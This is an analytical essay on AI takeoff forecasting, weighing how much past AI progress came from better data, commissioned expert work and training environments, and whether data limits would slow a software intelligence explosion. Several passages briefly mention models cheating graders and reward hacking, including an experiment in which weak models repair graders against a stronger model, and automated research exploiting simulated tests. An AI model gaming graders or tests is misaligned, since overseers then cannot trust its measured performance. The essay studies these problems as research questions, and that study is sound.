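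As a check, Byrnes considers nanochat, a small model by the researcher Andrej Karpathy that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training it cost $73, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019, a 600-fold drop. Byrnes suggests that the drop might come from 6× cheaper hardware, 5× better algorithms, 2.5× more efficient use of the hardware and 8× better data. These factors are guesses that multiply to the known total, so they show only that the account is possible.

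Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026), attributes less of the progress to data quality. An earlier reproduction of GPT-2 by Karpathy matched the largest original version on one benchmark after training on fewer than 30 billion tokens, compared with about 100 billion for the original. But OpenAI had probably trained on a much smaller dataset, repeated about ten times, so part of the saving came from having enough text to avoid repetition rather than from better text. Gundlach estimates that data quality alone contributed 2–4×, and better data and better use of it together around 10×.

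Algorithms also keep improving when the data does not change. In the nanoGPT speedrun, where everyone trains on the same dataset, Gundlach finds a gain of about 1.6× a year. Gundlach thinks data may matter more on specialised tests such as FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Developers are also more likely to commission expert work for such problems than for the tests in the GPT-2 comparisons.

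### Filtered text and commissioned work

All the numerical estimates of data's contribution concern text that people had already written for other purposes. Engineers filter this text by training a small model to recognise useful web pages, which can then sort billions of pages. Doubling the number of pages takes more computing but hardly any more human work. But each new skill needs new demonstrations or new tasks in an environment, which people must make unless a model can.

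| Source | Comparison | Gain attributed to data | Covers commissioned demonstrations or environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2012–2023, loss | None measured; up to about 3× from other studies | No |
| Patel and Han | 2019–2025, easy benchmarks | 12× | No |
| Byrnes | GPT-2 and nanochat | 8× (a guess) | No |
| Gundlach | GPT-2 and a 2024 copy | 2–4×, or about 10× with better use of data | No |
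| Millidge | Recent leading models | "A large fraction" | Yes, along with synthetic data |

None of these studies supports a particular estimate of how much past progress came from commissioned human work. Only Millidge includes such work, mentioning billions of dollars paid to doctors and other experts. That spending does not show how much their work helped, and Millidge also credits synthetic data.

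Better data could still account for a large share of past progress. Labellers preferred a small InstructGPT model to the original GPT-3, which was about 135 times its size. OpenAI pre-trained both sizes on the same amount of text, so, measured by labellers' preferences, the data from contractors improved the model more than a hundredfold increase in pre-training compute would have. The same data would have made practically no improvement in loss on web text. The gain also could not have been repeated with a second set of similar labels, because the first had already turned GPT-3 into an assistant.

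Even this gain did not come from the data alone, because the labels would have been much less useful without RLHF. A commenter on *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* similarly argues that RLVR tasks had little value before developers had the method. If neither the method nor the data achieves much without the other, there is no way to calculate how much of the gain came from each.

Later gains seem to have needed less new human work relative to their size. Ho's review cites an estimate that early reasoning models improved on some science and mathematics tests by as much as a roughly tenfold increase in training compute would have achieved. DeepSeek could train R1, one of these models, largely on existing mathematics and programming problems, but many professions have no similar collection of problems to train on.

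### What extending the trend assumes

Forecasters who extend the past trend need the missing share. Suppose software improves 10× a year, as Ho guesses, and part of that gain on the logarithmic scale comes from new commissioned human work. If the work stopped and nothing replaced it:

remaining yearly gain = 10^(1 − share from human work)

| Share from commissioned human work | Remaining yearly gain |
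|---|---|
| 10% | 7.9× |
| 25% | 5.6× |
| 50% | 3.2× |
| 75% | 1.8× |

If past gains depended on buying more data each year, keeping purchases at their present level might not sustain the trend either. Millidge has no firm figures but thinks spending on data has plausibly grown three- to fourfold a year, about as fast as spending on compute. At threefold growth, the roughly $6 billion that five large vendors take in annually would become $162 billion in three years. Developers probably could not sustain that growth for long, so the trend would come to depend on a substitute, such as tasks and graders that models make. DeepSeek and Xiaomi already produce many of their tasks this way, so the trend is unlikely to stop suddenly in fields where programs can check the work.

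Gains from filtering would face a different limit, because developers can only select so much from a fixed stock of web text. But filtering might improve faster once AI systems can do the research. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt pointed out to Patel and Han that automated researchers could improve datasets by trial and error, training models on different selections and comparing the results.

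If most past gains came from the Transformer having an advantage that grows with scale, the trend depends on ever larger training runs, which would not be available in a software intelligence explosion. Using figures from the first version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper, Forethought estimates that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every 7 months from 2017 to 2025, but would have halved only about every 13 months if training runs had stayed at a small fixed size. Ho considers an explosion less likely because of this dependence on scale, but adds that it may apply less to gains from data, so better environments might be enough to sustain rapid progress on fixed hardware.

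## How forecasts of AI takeoff model data and environments

Quantitative forecasts of AI takeoff estimate how quickly AI systems could go from automating AI research to far surpassing people at nearly every intellectual task. They extrapolate from past software progress, including any gains that came from better data. Only one of the five main forecasts treats data as a separate factor, and its numerical estimate leaves data out.

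### The growth equation

Most of these forecasts use a version of an equation for innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. In its simplest form for AI software:

growth rate of software = constant × research effort / (software level)^(1/r)

The software level is how much a developer gets out of a given amount of computing power. It rises faster with more research effort, but progress slows as the level rises because researchers have already found the easier improvements. The parameter r is the number of times the software level doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort.

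If people do the research, developers have to keep adding researchers to maintain the pace. If AI does it, better software increases the research effort, because the same chips can run more or better AI researchers. If doubling the software level doubles the research effort, progress accelerates when r is above 1 and slows down when r is below 1. The table shows how long successive doublings of software take if the first takes 12 months.

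| r | First doubling | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 12 months | 34 months | 96 months |
| 1.0 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 1.2 | 12 months | 10.7 months | 9.5 months |
| 3.6 | 12 months | 7.3 months | 4.4 months |

These values of r span the range that Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden estimate in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* Their median estimate is 1.2, and they see about a 60% chance that progress accelerates after the initial boost from automation.

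*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) gives a much higher figure. It accompanies AI 2027, a scenario in which AI research becomes fully automated in 2027. Kokotajlo and Lifland suppose that 10 years of human research produce an AI equal to a typical researcher at a leading company, and that 5 more produce one equal to the best. Going from 10 years to 15 is about 0.58 doublings of effort and makes research about five times as productive, or 2.3 doublings, so r is about 4 (2.3/0.58). The two estimates measure different things, since Davidson mainly looks at how much less compute developers need for the same result, while Kokotajlo and Lifland give more weight to abilities that older methods might never have reached with any amount of compute.

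### Where each forecast puts data

Kokotajlo and Lifland define software as algorithms and data together, so better data counts as software progress. They estimate how long it would take to get from a "superhuman coder", which can do all the coding in AI research, to a "superhuman AI researcher", which can also choose and interpret experiments. They give a 55% chance that the main obstacle is training environments that did not teach the missing skills. If better environments need no extra computing power, Kokotajlo and Lifland expect human engineers to take one to four years to design, build and test them, with a median of two.

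They then divide such times by a progress multiplier, which is how much faster software research goes with AI than without it. They estimate the multiplier at 5 for superhuman coders, which would cut two years to about five months. This calculation assumes that AI speeds up building environments as much as other research labour. If half of the two years were human data work that AI could not speed up, the job would take about 14 months.

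In December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced that forecast with its *AI Futures Model*. The model extrapolates METR's measurements of how long a coding task AI can complete, then adds the effects of AI coding, better choice of experiments, and growth in compute and staff. Lifland writes that it "implicitly assumes now that any data progress is proportional to algorithmic progress". He thinks data could be either more or less of a bottleneck, but guesses that modelling it would lengthen timelines a bit. Partly for this reason, and partly to allow for unknown errors in the model, he moved his median timeline from late 2030 to mid-2032.

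He made no such allowance for the period after AI automates coding. He adjusted the model's results for that period towards a faster takeoff, raising the chance of reaching superintelligence within three years from 43% to 60%, mainly because he thought AI would also automate hardware production and developers could shift to research that needs less compute. Kokotajlo thinks present methods could automate nearly all AI research if developers trained much larger systems on environments "orders of magnitude" more diverse, many with far longer tasks. His view therefore depends on a large supply of new environments, but the model has no input for them.

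Davidson and Houlden also count better data as part of software progress and list it among the gains that could make AI learn more efficiently than humans. They adjust r for limits on computing power. Davidson later wrote in *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (Forethought, 2026) that forecasts like this one are too aggressive if data quality becomes much harder to improve. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), an earlier Forethought report by Daniel Eth and Davidson (2025) tries to specify how human researchers, AI capabilities and experimental compute combine to produce algorithmic progress. Data is not one of these three inputs.

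GATE, Epoch AI's model of how AI affects the whole economy, builds on an older model by Davidson. The AI Futures Project says both models divide software and hardware research into many tasks and forecast how many AI can do. The share of automated tasks and the compute for experiments and AI labour then determine progress. In GATE, software research also depends on investment, which makes takeoff slower than in Davidson's model. Neither model's description includes a separate input for data.

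Kokotajlo and Lifland report that Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, two of Mechanize's founders, think r is probably near or below 1 after accounting for research's dependence on experimental compute and data. Kokotajlo and Lifland agree that these limits matter, but think r would stay well above 1.

Cunningham and colleagues treat data as a separate input. In their model with bottlenecks, algorithms, training compute and data together produce AI capabilities, which help to improve the algorithms. If data were short, each improvement in algorithms would add less to capabilities. Data can also strengthen this feedback in a further version of the model, where AI companies use their growing revenue to buy more data, which makes better AI and brings in more revenue.

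Cunningham and colleagues calibrate a model simpler than either version, with human researchers, AI researchers and experimental compute as its research inputs. They do so partly because feedback through the wider economy is slower, and they note that "minimal" estimates exist of what AI companies spend on data.

| Forecast | What drives software progress | Treatment of data |
|---|---|---|
| AI 2027 (Kokotajlo and Lifland) | Research time, multiplied by AI's speed-up | Part of software; building environments is research labour |
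| AI Futures Model (AI Futures Project) | Coding, choice of experiments, compute, staff | Moves in proportion to algorithms |
| Davidson and Houlden (Forethought) | AI research labour, adjusted for compute limits | Part of software progress |
| GATE | Automated tasks, compute, investment | No separate input |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Human and AI researchers, experimental compute | Separate in the theory, absent from the calibration |

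### Adding an input that AI cannot replace

Suppose progress depends equally on AI labour and on human data work, such as experts deciding what a task should require. AI labour grows tenfold while human data work grows by 20%. The effect on total research output depends on how easily one can replace the other:

| How the inputs combine | Output if AI labour grows 10× | Output if AI labour grows 1,000× |
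|---|---|---|
| AI can fully replace human work (average of the two) | 5.6× | 501× |
| AI can partly replace it (square root of their product) | 3.5× | 35× |
| AI can barely replace it (harmonic mean) | 2.1× | 2.4× |
| Human work is strictly required (the smaller of the two) | 1.2× | 1.2× |

If human data work is strictly required, extra AI labour adds nothing beyond the first 20%. With r at 1.2 and human data work growing 20% a year, software would eventually improve by only about 24% a year, compared with the threefold yearly gain in Cunningham and colleagues' calibration. The data industry is now growing much faster than 20% a year, but it would have to keep pace with AI labour that might grow a thousandfold.

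In the second row, where AI can partly replace people, the limit is milder. If human data work stays constant and has weight w in research output, progress accelerates only if:

r × (1 − w) > 1

With r at 1.2, a weight of 17% is enough to prevent acceleration. With r at 4, it would take 75%.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest estimating such weights from spending, since a company that spends its money well will spend on each input in proportion to its weight. Hovde estimated that each leading developer spends roughly $1 billion a year on annotation, while OpenAI's research and development compute is projected to cost about $19 billion in 2026. On those figures, data's weight is at most about 5%, which would lower an r of 1.2 only to 1.14.

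However, this method measures the weight only under present conditions. If AI can barely replace human data work, that work becomes relatively scarcer as AI labour gets cheaper, and its weight rises. Human data work could therefore become a severe bottleneck later even if it accounts for a small share of spending today.

The forecasters give several reasons to expect that AI can replace much of this work. Kokotajlo and Lifland write that "synthetic data will likely ameliorate this bottleneck", but they do not estimate by how much. Cunningham and colleagues think that filtering web text gives a one-time boost, but that developers may be able to expand and automate the supply of post-training data, including environments. They also cite Ho and colleagues' 2024 argument that most algorithmic progress lets a model learn more from the same data, which would make a shortage less likely. In a note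 for METR (2026), two of the paper's nine authors list data among several possible bottlenecks and say the evidence is not "overwhelming" for any of them.

### Lambert's criticism of AI 2027

Nathan Lambert argues that AI 2027 misjudges what holds research back. In Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, he writes that AI could speed up research a hundredfold or more only if writing code and using chips efficiently were the sole obstacles. In his experience, researchers make progress by "poking around the data", forming intuitions and making big bets on them. While building Tülu 3, for example, his team found that a small synthetic dataset for following instructions also improved the model's mathematics and reasoning. He calls this a lucky find that an AI could not have reached by steadily raising a score.

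Lambert also says AI companies pay up to millions of dollars for training data that looks almost identical to popular benchmarks. Rising scores on those benchmarks would then partly reflect which data companies bought. If this also applies to METR's coding tasks, a forecast that extrapolates from results on those tasks assumes companies will keep buying suitable data at a similar rate.

A reader who thinks a rapid intelligence explosion is likely replied to Lambert that AI 2027 already allows for much of this. In the forecast, superhuman coders speed up research only fivefold, and the reader's own estimate is threefold. The larger speedups come later, from AI systems that match the best human researchers at everything, including messy work with data.

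The reply is a good answer to the claim that data research requires judgement, because AI might acquire judgement. DeepSeek's and Xiaomi's agents now check attempts for misleading tests and reward hacks, which resembles the work Lambert describes. But even an AI that was an excellent researcher might need information that only people have, such as how an insurer settles an unusual claim, so the forecast would still need a separate input for that information.

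### Which results would change most

AI 2027's later stages would change most if human data work never sped up. Under Amdahl's law, the part of a job that cannot go faster limits how much the whole job can speed up. The table applies this law to the forecast's multipliers, assuming that human data work takes up 1% or 10% of research time.

| Milestone | AI 2027's multiplier | With 1% at human speed | With 10% at human speed |
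|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 | 4.8 | 3.6 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 | 20 | 7.4 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 | 72 | 9.7 |
| Superintelligence in all fields | 2,000 | 95 | 10 |

The early multipliers change little, but the last falls from 2,000 to 95 or 10. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that the final step, from superintelligent researcher to general superintelligence, would take people 95 years without AI's help. In their simulation, this step takes a median of about two months. With a multiplier of 10, it would take nearly ten years.

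Kokotajlo and Lifland reject this use of Amdahl's law because AI could also make the slow part more productive. An AI that picks experiments twice as well learns twice as much from each, even if every experiment takes as long as before. Similarly, an AI might learn more from each hour of an expert's time or ask better questions. But to keep a multiplier of 2,000 when 10% of the work stays at human speed, it would have to get about 200 times as much from each hour.

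Davidson and Houlden's 60% chance of acceleration is also sensitive to a data limit, because their median r is so close to 1. A data limit would change the AI Futures Model less. In that model's median case, better choice of experiments does not produce acceleration by itself, and each doubling of AI's speed-up of research takes 20% longer than the last. A data limit would mainly reduce the share of simulations in which the doublings get faster, which is currently 38%. GATE already ties software research to investment, so adding data that companies could buy would probably change it little, unless they could not buy the data quickly enough.

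In Cunningham and colleagues' analysis, data would affect when self-sustaining acceleration could begin more than whether it is happening now. They measure capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines benchmark scores. In their calibration, algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both tripled each year, which gives a return to research of 1. Acceleration then requires each extra point on the index to make research at least 15% more productive. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold speed-up after a gain of 16 points, or about 9% a point, and Cunningham and colleagues think even that is an overestimate.

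If half of the yearly gain (on a logarithmic scale) came from human data work that could not keep growing, the return would fall to 0.5 and the threshold would double to about 31%, leaving present progress further from self-sustaining acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues consider it possible that AI would rapidly get better at optimising algorithms while a shortage of data slowed its progress in most other work.

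## The dispute over whether data limits would stop a software feedback loop

Most takeoff forecasts have no separate input for data, so people have argued about its effect mainly in essays and interviews. In an essay published by Forethought in September 2026, Davidson makes the fullest case that data limits would slow a software intelligence explosion without stopping it. Tom Reed, a former researcher at the AI policy organisation GovAI, argues that AI confined to a data centre would lack real problems to learn from. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, thinks AI research offers AI unusually good material to practise on.

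Part of the disagreement arises because people have different periods in mind. Davidson separates the years before AI matches people at AI research, the software intelligence explosion, and the later spread of AI through the wider economy. A lack of insurance data, for example, could delay the automation of insurance without delaying the automation of AI research.

### Before AI research is automated

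Davidson accepts that data might significantly delay the automation of AI research. Shortages of good text already reduce the benefit of larger pre-training runs. Developers have plenty of code to train on but little material that shows good research judgement. If skills learned on one task continue to transfer poorly to others, developers may have to train models on most parts of the research workflow separately, using recordings of researchers' screens or environments built for each kind of work.

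Reed expects a longer delay. He told Transformer that AI needs more data before it can master research, because much of the necessary knowledge exists only in people's heads or depends on studies no one has run. He suspects that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC recorded and narrated their work, developers would need months of recordings to begin, and the first attempt to train on them would fail. He thinks such delays could extend a takeoff by several years. Chip-making is a poor example for a software intelligence explosion, in which hardware stays roughly fixed, but unwritten knowledge about how to choose experiments could cause the same difficulty.

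Greenblatt is more optimistic. In *Ryan Greenblatt*, an August 2026 debate with Patel on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he described environments in which a model has eight processors and must train a roughly GPT-2-sized network as well as it can. Developers could make many variations, such as training image classifiers or video generators. He thinks this work suits reinforcement learning even better than mathematics does. A mathematician often can't tell whether an unfinished proof is close to success, whereas someone trying to double the speed of a training run can see when they are halfway there. Improvements in machine learning also tend to add up without interfering with one another. He expects skills learned on these tasks to transfer to the rest of AI research fairly well, though not amazingly well.

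Patel objected that some important advances are new ways of thinking about a problem. Scaling laws, which predict how a model improves with more parameters and data, eventually helped developers train GPT-4, but rewarding a model for speeding up a small training run would have given it little incentive to look for them. Greenblatt replied that machine learning is shallow compared with mathematics, and that its main ideas, including scaling laws, are easy to explain. He thinks AI systems mostly lack taste in the details of experiments. For instance, developers could probably have got interesting results by training GPT-3 to reason step by step, but doing it well depended on choosing the right settings.

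Both men therefore expect AI to do well on the measurable parts of research, but they disagree about how much judgement it would acquire along the way. The experiment by Goel and colleagues suggests that it would acquire some, since training improved a model's research plans overall, although it made them less practical. Greenblatt says current systems match mediocre machine learning researchers, who he thinks aren't very helpful. His median date for the full automation of AI research is around 2031.

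### Better environments and the existing trend

Greenblatt (2025), in *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up*, argued that replacing AI companies' crude early environments with good ones was unlikely to cause the jump in progress that some people expected, because better environments had already helped to produce the progress of 2024 and 2025. A steady trend consists of many advances that each seem large to the people working on them, and it would slow without them. Moving staff to environments also takes them away from other work that may have been nearly as useful. A commenter replied that companies take about two years to get good at a new training method, so they would not use RLVR well until 2026 or 2027.

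Later measurements partly support Greenblatt, depending on which trend is used. He wrote that, by simple extrapolation, AI systems would succeed at month-long software tasks half the time by about September 2028. Starting from GPT-5's time horizon of 3.6 hours in August 2025, this implies a doubling about every 6.5 months and a horizon of roughly 7.5 hours by March 2026. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) puts Claude Mythos Preview, evaluated that March, at 16 hours or more. That is well above the extrapolation but close to the 19 hours implied by the 89-day doubling time that METR had reported in January for the period since 2024. Neither comparison shows the contribution of better training environments.

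Greenblatt also doubted that progress would jump when AI learned to build environments, because AI would help people build them long before it could do most of the work alone. He guessed that engineers need a few days to make a high-quality new class of environment. An AI would therefore have to complete 24-hour tasks at least 80% of the time, which he expected in about three years.

The 16-hour measurement is the length of task that the model completes 50% of the time, and METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks. The length that the model completes 80% of the time is shorter. The UK AI Security Institute (2026), in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, estimates that the 80% length doubles every 4.2 months. If it started at 3.2 hours, a fifth of the 50% length, it would reach 24 hours around March 2027 at that rate, about a year and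 a half earlier than Greenblatt guessed.

AI already builds environments in DeepSeek's and Xiaomi's pipelines, before reaching that level, though many of these environments are probably simpler than the ones Greenblatt had in mind. A developer also doesn't need 80% reliability if it can recognise failures. If a model builds a sound environment 30% of the time, the developer can keep those and discard the rest. Whether a model is useful for this work therefore depends as much on the quality of the checks as on the model's ability to build. With poor checks, even 80% reliability would leave many faulty environments in the training set.

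People also disagree about how much human effort the trend will require before automation. A commenter on Epoch AI's newsletter expects that by then AI companies will have spent tens of billions of dollars in total on environments covering all kinds of office and professional work, and gives this as a main reason to doubt that software alone could sustain an explosion. The spending forecast is plausible, because five large vendors already take in about $6 billion a year for training data of all kinds, which would total $30 billion over five years even without growth.

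Greenblatt is more cautious about how fast the spending can grow. In a reply under his essay, he predicted that companies would spend about a tenth as much on environments as on compute for reinforcement learning, because they have an established way to buy more compute but can't scale up building environments as quickly.

If past software progress depended on this spending, a forecast that assumes the same rate of progress without it is too optimistic. But AI companies would still own the environments when the explosion began, and they would not need new ones for every kind of office work to keep improving AI research. The spending is therefore a stronger argument against rapid progress across the whole economy than against a loop confined to AI research.

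### Two ways data could slow the explosion

Davidson treats a software intelligence explosion as starting when an AI company would make as much research progress with only its AI systems as with only its human researchers. He thinks the two together would then do perhaps ten times as much intellectual work as the researchers alone, because they have different strengths. If intellectual work and compute matter equally, software progress would speed up by a factor of the square root of ten, or about three.

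Davidson does not expect the quantity of data to be the problem. Forecasts of a software intelligence explosion extrapolate improvements that let developers get the same capability from less compute and less data, and researchers can reuse one dataset in any number of experiments. Forethought's earlier report, *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, examined limited compute and the months needed to train each model as the main obstacles. In the September essay, he adds two obstacles that concern the quality and coverage of data.

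Davidson calls the limit on quality the "human-quality ceiling", roughly the best data that developers can easily get from experts or from things experts have made. So far, developers have improved their data mostly by getting closer to this ceiling. OpenAI reportedly paid more than 100 former investment bankers about $150 an hour to build financial models for training. Once AI surpasses the experts, it has to construct better examples itself, by thinking for a long time about each one or by building tasks that require better software than any that exists. Davidson expects this to be harder but possible, because checking an answer is often easier than finding it. Experts already build environments for problems they cannot solve themselves.

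He calls the limit on coverage the "paradigm tax". Language models know today's methods from millions of articles, tutorials and programs that people wrote. If AI invents a replacement for the Transformer, no such material will exist, and the AI may be worse at research with the new method than with the old one. A few AI-written papers would not be enough, because current models have low sample efficiency, meaning that they need far more data than people to learn the same thing. Davidson puts the difference at five or six orders of magnitude. AI would therefore have to generate a large and varied body of examples, or the developer would have to pass over some promising methods.

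Davidson thinks AI companies can overcome both problems. They can watch AI fail at real research in-house, and human experts can help them write demonstrations and tests until fairly late in the explosion. He did not calculate the delay, but he would be surprised if the two problems together made the explosion take more than twice as long.

A reader of the essay's version in Forethought's newsletter questioned whether an explosion could start under these conditions. The reader argued that researchers have to learn from few examples to keep good taste while methods change, so acceleration without more compute may be difficult or impossible until AI is about as sample-efficient as people. If so, poor sample efficiency would prevent an explosion from starting, not just slow its early stages. Davidson's definition allows AI to match human researchers before it reaches that level of sample efficiency,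 by being faster, more numerous and better informed. Greenblatt and Patel disagree about whether those advantages can make up for weak judgement.

### Constant and growing handicaps

Davidson's most important claim is that these problems would slow the explosion but not stop it from accelerating. In his example, AI takes four months to go from human level to somewhat superhuman and one more month to reach superintelligence. With a data limit, the two stages might take six months and one and a half. Both stages are 50% longer, but the second still takes only a quarter as long as the first.

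This is correct if the handicap is the same at every step, but not if it grows quickly enough. The table shows how many months each of four equal steps in capability would take. In the last column, the handicap is 1.2 at the first step, 1.5 at the second and 1.8 from then on.

| Step | No data limit | Every step takes 1.5 times as long | Handicap multiplies by 1.5 at every step | Handicap rises to 1.8 and stays there |
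|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 18 | 18 | 14.4 |
| Second | 8 | 12 | 18 | 12 |
| Third | 5.3 | 8 | 18 | 9.6 |
| Fourth | 3.6 | 5.3 | 18 | 6.4 |

Without a data limit, each step takes two thirds as long as the one before. A handicap that grows by half each time cancels this exactly. In general, progress accelerates only if:

(length of a step / length of the previous step, without the handicap) × growth of the handicap per step < 1

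The stronger the acceleration would otherwise be, the faster the handicap has to grow to stop it. In Davidson's four-month and one-month example, the handicap would have to quadruple between the two stages. But in the median estimate from his earlier forecast with Houlden, each doubling of software takes only about 11% less time than the last, so a handicap that grew by just over 12% per doubling would be enough.

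Losing access to better human examples is more like the table's last column than its third. Human data becomes less useful as AI research moves away from what people have written about, but once it is useless, the loss cannot get worse. Davidson also describes a version in which passing the ceiling helps. If data becomes gradually harder to improve as it nears the human level, past progress already includes a slowdown every year, and those slowdowns would end once AI passed that level. He thinks a single slowdown at the ceiling is more likely.

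The work of checking new material could keep growing, however. Rajan's audit showed that graders need repair as models get better at cheating. Judging a research decision may also require longer and larger experiments as the easy discoveries run out. In Interconnects, Lambert writes that "every subsequent task is getting more expensive to solve", though this is an observation about the field, not a measurement. Greenblatt expects methods for generating data to carry over to later models less well than other advances. This alone would not make the handicap grow, because the amount of work repeated for each new model would stay the same.

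Better models also reduce the cost of making and checking data. In Zeng and colleagues' experiment, for example, fairly weak models repaired graders well enough to stop most cheating by a much stronger model that could not see the graders. Davidson adds that training data has already come close to the human-quality ceiling in many fields, and that software progress may not have slowed there. If it hasn't, the ceiling probably has a small effect. But spending on data rose quickly over the same period, which could have hidden a growing effect.

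The evidence suggests that data limits are a roughly constant handicap in the parts of AI research that have a clear score. For example, timing how long a run takes to reach a fixed training loss is no harder when the run sets a new record. Research judgement is different because it may get harder to find out whether a decision was good with each advance, and no one has measured how fast. Davidson's claim therefore seems right about the effect of losing human examples, but checking new examples could still become more of a burden over time.

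### Practice on real problems

In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) argues that automated AI research would not quickly produce an AI that is superhuman in every field. Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. Reed thinks an AI that improved itself inside a data centre would become very good at tests without becoming equally good at the work those tests are meant to measure.

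Reed argues that AI systems become good at what they can practise, and that for most work they have only descriptions to learn from. A model can study programming directly because programmers publish their programs, but people who negotiate with investors publish advice about negotiating, not records of their negotiations. Reed compares this to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. Greater sample efficiency doesn't help much if the relevant data doesn't exist, because even a perfect learner needs some examples.

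Reed gives two reasons to expect that developers would fail if they tried to simulate the missing practice. First, an AI that does not understand a job cannot tell whether it is succeeding at a realistic version of it. He notes that maintainers of software projects would reject almost half of the SWE-bench solutions that automatic graders accept. Second, some information doesn't exist until people act. For example, no simulation can reveal whether customers will like a new restaurant if the customers themselves don't yet know.

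This applies least to AI research. In a footnote, Reed calls coding a clear exception because a company such as Anthropic is its own customer. An AI company can try a new training method and measure the result, and its own engineers can say whether a coding model helps them. Reed's comments to Transformer about the data needed for AI research are therefore more pessimistic than his essay, which is mainly about other fields.

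Goodhart's law still applies to AI research in the real setting, however. A company can measure a model's loss directly, but the goal is a model that is useful for many kinds of work. The company has to rely on benchmarks or customers to judge how well the model does work that the company doesn't do itself. Suppose automated researchers find a method that raises scores on a simulated insurance office. Without real claims, they can't tell whether the method improved the model's understanding of insurance or only its ability to exploit the simulation. They could make rapid progress in training speed, loss and coding while their progress elsewhere remained uncertain.

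The same tendency worries people who expect a fast takeoff. According to *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Ryan Greenblatt*, a response to the August debate by a writer closer to Greenblatt's view than Patel's, automated AI research would by default focus on what can be measured, which would make its failures worse. Reed expects poor measures to limit how capable AI becomes, whereas this response treats them as a danger of rapid progress.

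### The wider economy afterwards

Davidson replies to Reed that the explosion would produce a better learning method, so AI would need little data for each new job. A network trained to play chess is useless at Go, but the AlphaZero learning method has trained networks to master each game. Researchers developed the Transformer for text, and it also works for images, sound and robot control. An AI company could develop learning methods on some digital tasks, test them on very different ones, and keep those that work on both.

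These examples support the idea that learning methods transfer better than trained models, but all are successes chosen in hindsight. AlphaZero also had the exact rules of each game and a clear winner to learn from, which most jobs lack. Reed doubts that AI researchers could recognise a good general learning method without a varied set of real problems. Davidson's test on unfamiliar digital tasks would help, although it can't show how well a method works under conditions that no digital task includes.

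Davidson calculates that if the method did learn as efficiently as people, 1,000 people recording their work for four months would give it about 300 years of experience in a job. He is more uncertain whether companies would share such records. A business might refuse because its records are its main advantage over competitors, or hold out for a better price once others have sold theirs. He expects many to agree to share them if the resulting AI works only for them, and guesses that AI could learn most work in competitive industries within a year of the explosion. Reed expects progress to depend on slow and expensive deployment, possibly one industry at a time.

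### Questions that evidence could settle

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill of Epoch AI argue that the debate about a software intelligence explosion rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realise. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill propose, among other things, experiments that isolate how much of past software progress came from data. The disagreements between Davidson, Reed, Greenblatt and Patel also depend on questions that AI companies could investigate now:

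| Question | A result that would favour a fast loop | A result that would favour a lasting data limit |
|---|---|---|
| Does training on small research tasks improve judgement about large ones? | Models choose large experiments better after the training | Models improve only on small experiments |
| Does a sound new task cost more to make and check for each generation of models? | Human hours and compute per task stay level or fall | Both keep rising, even with AI help |
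| How well can a model use a method that no one has written about? | It masters the method from a few papers and some practice | It needs a large body of examples for every new method |
| Do learning methods developed on some digital tasks work on very different ones? | They need few examples in each new field | They need large new datasets each time |
| Do gains in simulated work carry over to real work? | Customers see about the same gains as the tests show | Test scores rise much faster than usefulness |

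A company could study the third question without waiting for AI to invent anything. It could remove nearly all text about one existing method, such as mixture-of-experts models, from a pre-training set and train a model on the rest. It could then give that model the original papers and compare its research with that of a model trained on the full set. The difference between them would directly measure the paradigm tax for that method, and repeating the experiment with stronger models would show whether the tax is growing or shrinking.
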